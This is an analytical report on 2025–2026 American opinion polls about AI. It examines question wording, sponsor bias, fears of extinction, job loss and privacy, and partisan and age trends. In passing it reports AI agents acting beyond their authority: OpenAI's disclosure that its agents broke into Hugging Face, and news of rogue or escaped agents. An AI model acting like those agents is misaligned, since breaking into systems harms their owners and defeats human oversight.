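The report also mentions "split-sample experiments", in which a pollster gives each half of the sample a different wording. But the crosstabs show that nearly everyone answered all six of the questions on government review and safety standards that opened the AI part of the poll. People who have just supported government testing may want to stay consistent when a similar question follows, which makes the agreement between the versions less impressive.

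Most voters still supported oversight when the question included counterarguments. Required review got 65 percent support with no objection in the question, and a formal review process got the same support with a list of objections. Support was lowest, at 55 percent, in the question with the fullest case against the policy, but that question was also about international cooperation, which some voters dislike for other reasons. A fair estimate from this poll is that 55 to 71 percent support some form of binding oversight after hearing the other side. The 78 percent figure mostly reflects how unattractive voters found "no regulation".

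The institute put a higher figure on the cover of its report, the 86 percent who agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". This is weaker evidence because people were asked only to agree or disagree with a statement, the format most open to yes-saying, and the statement mentioned no drawback. Eighty-four percent agreed with another statement, that there is "a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it. Respondents who doubted the risk but still wanted Congress to act had no good answer to choose. Bogus respondents who agree with everything could explain a few percentage points of these results, but they could not account for a majority.

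### What a middle option does

Roser excluded opt-in panels and compared five surveys from 2026 that used probability samples of US adults. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. Nine percent were more excited than concerned, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 37 percent felt both equally. A Gallup and Bentley University survey of 3,270 adults also found that 9 percent gave a positive answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by phone whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent said more good.

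Quinnipiac's negative share was 55 percent, only three points above Pew Research Center's, but its positive share was 25 points higher. The two questions don't quite measure the same thing, because it is easier to call something positive than to be excited about it. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that most people in the middle lean towards optimism when pressed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also offered a middle answer, and 35 percent chose it, about as many as in the Pew survey. But 18 percent expected AI's impact on the country to be positive, twice the share in Pew's survey who were "more excited than concerned", and only 39 percent expected it to be negative.

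Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In the fifth, which Ipsos carried out in October, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent extremely good. The surveys strongly support Roser's conclusion that more Americans are negative than positive, but the margin depends on the question. The ratio was nearly six to one in the Pew Research Center survey and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

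Negative views of AI can lose their lead over positive ones when the question is about a familiar product or a person's general outlook. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 39 percent gave each answer. In a Blue Rose Research survey that month, 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent were pessimistic, though 57 percent said AI was moving too fast.

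Adding a middle option can also show support for a policy that a two-way question would miss. When the AI Policy Institute asked about state AI laws, 20 percent of respondents wanted states to set their own rules and 16 percent wanted to bar them from doing so. Half chose the middle option, that states should regulate until Congress passes federal legislation.

### Sponsors and one-sided choices

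A poll's sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the subject, the wording and the number in the headline. The AI Policy Institute says in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* that Daniel Colson founded it to advocate oversight that would reduce catastrophic risks, and its polls are mostly about such risks. TechNet, a technology industry lobby group, asked about "AI tools" instead. In its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 58 percent of voters were optimistic that these tools would have a positive impact on their lives. Both organisations may have measured opinion correctly, since someone can like a program that drafts emails and still want the government to test the next generation of models for bioweapon risks.

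Demand Progress, which campaigns for tighter rules, had the Bullfinch Group survey 2,000 adults in September 2025. One question asked whether to put government oversight or speed first. It was reasonably even-handed, since it gave a drawback for each choice (slower progress for oversight, less oversight for speed), but it had no option to leave oversight as it was. Among all adults, 54 percent chose oversight, 23 percent chose speed and 23 percent were unsure. Among registered voters, 57 percent chose oversight.

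The question on legal liability was lopsided. Respondents could say that people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold companies liable, or that Congress should protect companies whose AI causes unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Hardly anyone would defend the second option in those words, and the question did not mention any drawback of liability, such as companies withdrawing useful products. Liability won 59% to 20%, and the 20% who chose to protect companies may reflect inattention more than views on liability law.

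Demand Progress also asked simply whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76 percent of adults said yes. The closest question in the AI Policy Institute poll included arguments for and against a bill requiring safety tests before release, and 71 percent supported the bill. The samples and policies differ, but the one-sided question seems to have inflated support only modestly, if at all.

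Polls without an advocacy sponsor also include one-sided choices. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the December 2025 Fox News poll, in which 80 percent of voters preferred "careful" AI development and 19 percent preferred "rapid" development to stay ahead of China.

Few people like to reject a careful approach, and respondents were not told that being careful would take longer. They also had no answer to choose if they thought the country could be quick and careful at once. Balara's report for Fox News nonetheless ran under a headline saying that voters want to "go slow". Six weeks later, the same two firms asked another sample of registered voters about the pace of AI use. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, reports that six in ten said "too quickly" and one in three chose "about the right pace". Sixty percent is the better estimate of how many voters want AI to move more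 slowly, and it is close to what AP-NORC and Pew Research Center found in 2026.

### Unfamiliar subjects and absolute statements

Many respondents have never thought about licensing AI models or about which level of government should regulate them, but most will pick an answer if a pollster asks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center counts "not sure" answers, which show where many people lack a firm opinion. Only 8 percent were unsure about AI's overall impact on the country, but 30 percent were unsure how AI would affect competition with China, and 33 percent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation. In the Fox News poll, only 1 percent answered "don't know" to a choice that involved the race with China, and many of the voters surveyed probably formed their opinion during the call.

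Still, people's general attitude to AI seems about as stable as their reports of how often they use it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and compared their answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in people's relative positions and 0 is no relation, their views of AI's impact on the country scored 0.64 and their reports of how often they used AI scored 0.66. Nobody appears to have run the same test on opinions about superintelligence, which most people have had less reason to form.

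Pollsters can also leave out the answer options. In spring 2026, 1,087 adults said aloud how they felt about AI for Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026). The largest group, 33 percent, was concerned but had mixed feelings. A question with only two options would push these people to pick one.

Absolute statements distort answers in a different way. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. Of these, 49.5 percent disagreed, 26.5 percent agreed and 24 percent did neither. This does not necessarily contradict the polls on stopping superintelligence, because the statement leaves no room for conditions, and a supporter of strict regulation or even a long pause could reject it. Respondents had also just read a definition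 of AI with examples such as self-driving cars, photo applications that recognise faces and apps that recommend films. In the same survey, 59 percent thought that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. Respondents answered in October 2025, although the university published the results in June 2026, so the survey cannot show how people reacted to events in 2026.

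In the Wisconsin survey, 26.5 percent agreed that it is wrong to create any AI at all, even for film recommendations. That is surprisingly high, because shortly before, only 17 percent had told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, a far more powerful technology. The higher figure may not reflect stronger opposition, since Bryson Gillette's respondents could choose a conditional halt instead, while some in the Wisconsin survey may have chosen "agree" to express unease or because they tend to agree with survey statements.

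### Questions to ask about a poll on AI

- Who paid for it, and did they publish every question in order, with all the answers?
- How did people get into the sample? "Nationally representative" may only mean that the pollster weighted volunteers by age, sex and a few other features.
- What did respondents think they were judging: a chatbot, the companies, or a future system that the pollster had just described to them?
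- Which answer would someone choose who wanted AI to continue under strict conditions? If there is none, those people are hidden in the other answers.
- Did the question give the drawbacks of each option, or only of the one the sponsor dislikes?
- Could people say that they did not know, and how many did?
- If the headline is about young people or one party, how many of them did the pollster interview?
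- Has a pollster with other interests asked about the same policy in different words, and did the majority survive?

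## What people fear from advanced AI

Nearly three in four Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only about a quarter of voters think it is likely to cause extinction. Majorities also expect AI to damage privacy, children's safety and jobs. Most polls let people name as many fears as they like, so it is hard to tell which fears matter most to them.

### Human survival

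In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

People can be concerned about an outcome they don't expect, because concern depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent could both truthfully say they are very concerned.

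A Politico poll conducted two weeks earlier asked adults how large the risk was. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. These groups total 63 percent, which news reports rounded up to about two-thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

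These answers come closer to a probability, but people attach different numbers to the same word. A one in five chance might be a moderate risk for a flight delay, but hardly anyone would call it moderate for a crash. The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline also goes beyond the poll, which measured beliefs about risk. When Rutgers asked about feelings in August, half of Americans said they were worried about AI.

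The polling firm Public First interviewed Politico's 2,064 respondents online between 13 and 15 September. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic five days before the interviews began, and Amodei had just published his first essay on pacing, so that week's headlines may have raised the numbers somewhat. The reported margin of error of 2.2 points does not account for weighting.

Far fewer people think extinction is likely. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The Future of Life Institute (2025) got a higher figure with a conditional question. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone could agree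 with that and still expect proper safeguards, or take "significant harm" to mean mass unemployment.

None of these pollsters asked the public for a probability. Such a question would also be imperfect, since people often say "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea. The 27 percent in The Argument's poll is probably the best available estimate of how many voters expect extinction, although "likely" had no time frame and some of them may have been thinking of the distant future.

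Very few of these voters treat the danger as a political priority. In the same poll, 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 25 percent thought extinction likely without naming AI, and about 2 percent did both. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. Helplessness may be another reason. Fortune reported that Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver worried about his job, also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Some respondents may also not firmly believe the answer they gave about extinction. The poll took place before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the issue may matter to more voters now.

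### Loss of control and misuse

AI systems could cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions, or people could use AI as a weapon. Quinnipiac University pollsters asked respondents which concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Two percent volunteered that they expected no harm, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

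Misuse came out well ahead of rogue AI, even though the poll followed a summer of news about rogue agents. Misuse is easier to imagine, since everyone knows of criminals and hostile governments, while an AI system with aims of its own is still unfamiliar to most people. Respondents had to choose between the two, so someone who finds misuse only slightly more worrying counts the same as someone who thinks rogue AI is nonsense. The poll therefore can't show that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse, as Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded.

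In the Quinnipiac poll, 33 percent put autonomous agents first among their worries about AI. CBS News found in the same month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so many people who put another worry first are evidently worried about this too.

People who mainly fear misuse may be content with rules about who can use powerful models and for what, while people who fear loss of control have more reason to want companies to stop building them. The 52–33 split may help explain why safety standards are more popular than a halt, though neither pollster has published answers that would test this.

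### Jobs, privacy, children and electricity bills

In an Associated Press-NORC poll of September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune. Most also rated minimising environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half said the same of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries.

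Respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up first. "Human control" is also a broad phrase that covers both keeping a superintelligence from escaping and having a person decide on a loan application or a medical treatment.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its random panel whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on each of 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents who chose neither expected an equal mix of good and bad.

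| Area | Negative | Positive | Not sure | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | 8% | June–July |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | 12% | June–July |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | 7% | June–July |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% | 9% | June–July |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% | 15% | June–July |
| Mental health and well-being | 48% | 17% | 14% | February–March |
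| Creative arts | 43% | 22% | 10% | February–March |
| US competition with China | 43% | 5% | 30% | February–March |
| Education and skills | 40% | 29% | 7% | June–July |
| The economy | 38% | 19% | 17% | February–March |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% | 26% | February–March |
| Government services | 31% | 24% | 17% | February–March |
| Medical research and discoveries | 16% | 57% | 10% | February–March |

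The Annenberg Public Policy Center warns against treating this as a single ranking, because it asked about the areas in two waves. The figure for utility costs in particular may be out of date, since opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the waves. About a quarter of respondents had no opinion on utility costs, and about half of the rest expected a negative impact. The list has no item on extinction or loss of control, so it can't show how fears of these compare with fears about privacy.

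Privacy also came out worst when Fox News asked registered voters in April whether AI helps or hurts. Sixty-three percent said it hurts privacy and 13 percent said it helps, compared with 56 and 21 percent for job creation (Balara, 2026). Privacy gets much less attention than jobs or extinction in the political dispute over AI. One likely reason voters still worry about it is that companies have been collecting people's data for decades, so they don't have to imagine a future system to be concerned.

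Estimates of how many people fear for jobs depend on the question. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65 percent expected AI to decrease the number of jobs, 18 percent expected an increase and 17 percent expected no effect. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* cites a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade and 6 percent expected more.

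People are much less worried about their own jobs than about other people's jobs or jobs in the country as a whole. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first wave, 29 percent of adults feared that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, 41 percent did not, and most of the rest were not working. Among people with jobs, about four in ten had this fear. Similarly, in the Fox News poll, 56 percent thought AI hurts job creation, but only 30 percent thought it hurts their own lives, and 26 percent thought it helps them.

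Many people still expect AI to make the country richer. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create more jobs. Overall sentiment was negative, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. If growth arrives without jobs, most of the gains will go to the technology's owners, and few people expect to be among them.

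Some people who expect harm from AI also expect benefits. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 69.5 percent of adults thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7 percent thought it would have valuable ones. More people agreed that it would make life better for the average person (45.4 percent) than worse (34.9 percent).

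### Distrust of the people in charge

The leaders of AI companies are among the least trusted people in the dispute over AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45 percent who had none, and only 3 percent had a lot. In the survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Distrust of AI companies adds to each of the other fears. The companies promise to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, but anyone who doesn't believe them has reason to worry even about a risk that careful developers could keep small.

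Many Americans also suspect AI companies' motives. When CBS News asked in its May poll why these companies encourage people to use AI, 78 percent thought they wanted more power for themselves, 78 percent thought they wanted to replace workers, and 71 percent thought they wanted to make scientific advances. This question comes closer than any other in these polls to measuring fear of concentrated power, but the evidence is indirect, because someone can believe that companies want power without thinking they will get a dangerous amount of it.

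Despite this distrust, most people don't dismiss the industry's warnings. About half of the respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26 percent thought they say it as marketing, according to The Express Tribune. Believing that the warnings are sincere is consistent with distrust, because people have good reason to trust company leaders less if they think those leaders are building something they fear.

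Americans don't have much more confidence in government, so although large majorities want AI to stay under human control, they doubt most of the people who might control it. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes scepticism across age groups and education levels, although Republicans were divided. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do better and 21 percent the Republicans.

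### The futures that AI companies hope for

Pollsters usually ask about AI going wrong. In late 2026, Blue Rose Research instead asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that people in the AI industry would consider a success. Most respondents did not want those futures, according to *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026).

Sixty-five percent of respondents opposed a world without work, 20 percent welcomed it and 15 percent were unsure. That level of support is similar to the 23 percent who, Teslo notes, backed a US takeover of Greenland in a Pew Research Center poll. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI. Fifty-nine percent rejected the idea of living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

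Teslo calls this "a rejection of AI gone right". Companies put much of their safety work into preventing extinction, assuming that if humanity survives, the world with advanced AI will be a good one. If most people don't want that world either, solving the alignment problem would not win them over. Teslo suggests that people sense what researchers call gradual disempowerment. Ordinary people have influence because employers need their labour and institutions need their participation, and they could lose that influence even if no AI system ever rebelled.

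Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, told the group Palisade Research in an interview that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," Lin said.

The survey is good evidence that handing over work and decisions to machines is unpopular, but weaker evidence that people reject everything AI companies promise. Teslo is right to limit the claim to social and economic matters, because 57 percent of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents expected AI to benefit medical research. Also, not every company says it wants a world run by superintelligent AI. Amodei's proposals for pacing, for instance, are meant to keep humans in control.

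Respondents' answers about work depend on what they pictured. "A world without work" could mean early retirement on a good income, or unemployment on a small government payment. Voters told The Argument that they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems, but as its editor Jerusalem Demsas pointed out, it matters greatly whether that income is $15,000 or $50,000. Money is probably only part of the objection. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), based on a survey of US adults, reports that people also fear jobs will mean less to those who do them, and that their well-being will suffer.

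Blue Rose Research also found that 58 percent would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and that 45 percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. In the Politico poll, 48 percent thought AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because of the benefits. The 58, 45 and 48 percent are all well above the 30 percent who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll, which also offered "slow down". A button is an especially easy way to stop AI, since it would presumably work immediately and everywhere, with no need to enforce a treaty or predict what China would do.

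### The public and AI researchers

The public and AI experts differ most over whether AI will benefit them and the country. Pew Research Center asked about 5,400 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts the same questions in the second half of 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts, but 17 percent of the public, thought AI would have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts.

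The public and the experts hardly differed on regulation. Fifty-eight percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The experts' optimism evidently didn't depend on leaving companies alone. They also had better prospects than most people, because AI was creating jobs and raising salaries in their field.

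For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

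A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent would probably answer "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll and might call the risk significant in Politico's, but would not call extinction likely in The Argument's. Researchers and the public may therefore not differ much on questions about concern. The gap is between the 27 percent of voters who think extinction is likely and the typical researcher, who thinks it is improbable but far too likely to ignore.

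Both surveys of experts are old for such a fast-moving field. They predate the incidents of 2026, and some researchers have probably become more worried since then.

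## How American opinion changed, and in which groups

Americans became much more worried about AI in the first half of 2023. Over the next two years, their opinion stayed about the same or improved slightly. Between 2025 and 2026 it became more negative on most measures, and that last change was largest among young adults and Democrats.

Only a question repeated in the same or nearly the same words can show a trend. In April 2025, for example, 59 percent of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances". In March 2026, 43 percent said the same about "health care". The difference may not reflect a loss of confidence, because someone can hope that AI will discover new drugs without wanting it used in their own diagnosis.

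### Three repeated questions

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series. Every year since 2021, Pew has asked its random panel whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2026 |
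|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly the whole increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old during the December interviews. By August, people had seen GPT-4 and two open letters, one of which mentioned extinction. Since then the total has stayed between 50 and 52 percent, and differences that small may be chance. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 percent in 2021 to 10 percent in 2023, and was 9 percent in 2026.

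The question's wording changed once. In 2021 it was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, according to Roser. This probably doesn't explain the jump, because Pew Research Center attaches a note only to the 2021 wave in its list of results, and concern was almost the same in 2022.

Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. "More harm" rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and was essentially unchanged at 53 percent in September 2026. Between the first two polls, "more good" fell only from 38 to 34 percent, while the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent. Many of the new pessimists may therefore have had no opinion before. Among people with an opinion, "more harm" rose from 54 to 62 percent, a smaller increase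 but still too large to be chance.

Gallup and Bentley University found a different trend. The share of adults who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years, then fell from 31 to 27 percent.

The most likely explanation for the improvement is that the 2023 survey was taken at a moment of alarm, which then faded among older adults as AI became familiar. Among adults under 30, "more harm" was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026, so they were already turning against AI when the national figure was at its most favourable. If they make up about a fifth of adults, "more harm" among everyone else fell from roughly 42 to 30 percent and then rose to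 37. The fall is consistent with Pew's figures, in which concern among people aged 50 to 64 dropped by seven points between 2023 and 2025.

In the Gallup series, opinion of AI worsened sharply between 2025 and 2026, which returned it almost to its 2023 level. Over the same year, negative answers rose by 11 points at Quinnipiac, eight at Gallup and two at Pew. The difference may be partly because Pew asks about feelings. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025, and has since come to expect actual harm, would count as a new pessimist for Gallup but not for Pew.

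### Young and old adults

In 2021 adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in Pew's survey. In 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited, and people aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned. While the national total has stayed flat since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Results for age groups have wider margins of error than the total, but concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell in three surveys in a row. Only 8 percent of that group were more excited than concerned in 2026, so most of those who left the concerned group must have moved to "both equally".

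Many young adults evidently changed their minds, because turnover in the age group can't explain much of the 13-point rise in concern. In three years, about a quarter of people aged 18 to 29 turn 30, and younger people replace them. To produce the whole rise on their own, the newcomers would have to be about 50 points more concerned than the people they replaced.

Adults under 30 also lost trust in businesses' use of AI. In the Gallup survey, the share with at least some trust fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, and the share with none rose from 29 to 41 percent. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about how AI will affect patients' health.

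Whether young adults are now the most negative group depends on the question. In February 2026, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But in a Quinnipiac poll a month later, 35 percent of Generation Z said they were very concerned about AI, slightly fewer than the 39 percent of baby boomers. Young adults stand out more when asked about a particular use. Sixty-nine percent of Generation Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 24 percent supported it, while the oldest respondents were narrowly in favour.

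### Women, income and use

Women now use chatbots almost as much as men but are still more negative about AI. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share using chatbots rose from 28 to 47 percent among women and from 39 to 50 percent among men, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Among women, 33 percent expected AI to affect their own lives negatively and 17 percent positively, while men were almost evenly split. Women were also more likely than men to think AI is advancing too quickly (68 to 58 percent). More men than women used chatbots every day and said that chatbots helped their productivity, so men may still benefit more.

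The income gap is larger. In April 2025, 60 percent of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 30 percent expected more harm. Among people with household incomes below $50,000, 26 percent expected more good and 59 percent more harm. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 52 percent of the highest income group were excited about AI, as were 29 percent of the lowest. Balara reports that in April 2026 a small majority of voters in households with incomes of at least $100,000 had a favourable view of AI, while 60 percent of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one. Richer people may expect to share in the profits, or may like AI more because they use it more. In the 2025 poll, 35 percent of the highest income group used AI tools very often, compared with 10 percent of the lowest.

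Frequent users of AI trust it much more than non-users do. In April 2025, 43 percent of very frequent users thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 11 percent of people who never used it. Trust and use probably each lead to the other.

Americans who say they know more about AI seem to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be excited, at 44 percent compared with 12 percent. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64 percent two years earlier. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, concluded from the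 rise in both knowledge and negative views that people want AI less as they learn more about it. But both national averages can rise without the same people becoming more knowledgeable and more negative.

Use of AI has risen while approval has fallen, partly because people judge their own use separately from what AI does to everyone. In Pew's surveys, chatbot use went from 33 percent of adults in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, although the wording of that question changed too. In February 2026, 30 percent of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it, but 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society and only 16 percent expected it to be good. A student may write essays faster with a chatbot, think that schools would be better without chatbots, and keep using one because everyone else in the class does.

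Thirty-eight percent of people with jobs used chatbots at work, and some of them presumably did so because their employer wanted them to. High use is therefore weak evidence that the public is content with AI, though it does suggest that many people value what chatbots do for them.

### Democrats and Republicans

Republicans and Democrats are now about equally concerned about AI. In 2021 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about it (Tech Brew, *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, 2025). The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 percent (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025).

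A year later, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to a Pew report of September 2026 that Roser cites. The share had been 13 points higher among Republicans in 2023, but was now seven points higher among Democrats. The national share was the same in both years, so the changes in the two parties cancelled out.

This appears to conflict with what the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a few months earlier. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), based on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, describes AI regulation as unusually unpolarised. Respondents compared how Donald Trump was handling eight policy areas with how Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled them. On AI regulation, 24 percent thought Harris would have done about the same, the highest share for any area.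 The political scientist Matt Levendusky called the lack of polarisation "particularly striking" and saw an opening for whichever party can convince voters that it has the right approach.

But AI regulation was unpolarised only in comparison with other issues. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have handled it better. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, compared with about 75 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The question also measures loyalty to two politicians more than opinions about AI. Majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, which is better evidence of agreement, but the share was 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. Among people with jobs, 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans were worried about losing work to AI. The party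 gap that Pew reported in September already existed in the spring.

The partisan gap is widest in how strongly people feel about AI. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that Konduparty reported in June found that 61 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans worried about someone in their household losing a job to AI. In September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

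The change of government in January 2025 probably explains part of this. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. Republicans and Democrats were equally sceptical in 2024 that US companies would develop AI responsibly, but two years later 65 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the companies to do so, compared with 53 percent of Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) found the same pattern in the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations and linked it to an administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight.

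Party politics can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president. Voters also haven't settled on a party to trust on AI. Balara reports that 51 percent preferred the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reports that voters in an NBC News survey did not think either party was handling AI policy well.

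### Possible causes

The most dramatic events came too late to have caused the general turn against AI. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Quinnipiac had already recorded a rise by March, Gallup interviewed in May and Pew in June, and Pew's September report used its June interviews. Quinnipiac's figure for daily harm did not rise between March and September, despite alarming news over the summer.

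The incidents may still have affected opinion. A question about day-to-day life may not capture fear of escaped agents, and YouGov described concerns as rising quickly in September. Quinnipiac's question about threats to human survival would be a better test, but there is no earlier result to compare it with.

Fear for jobs fits the dates better. The table compares Quinnipiac's results from before and after the main rise.

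| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (people with jobs) | 21% | 30% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | 73% | 76% |
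| AI's information is trustworthy only some of the time or hardly ever | 75% | 76% |

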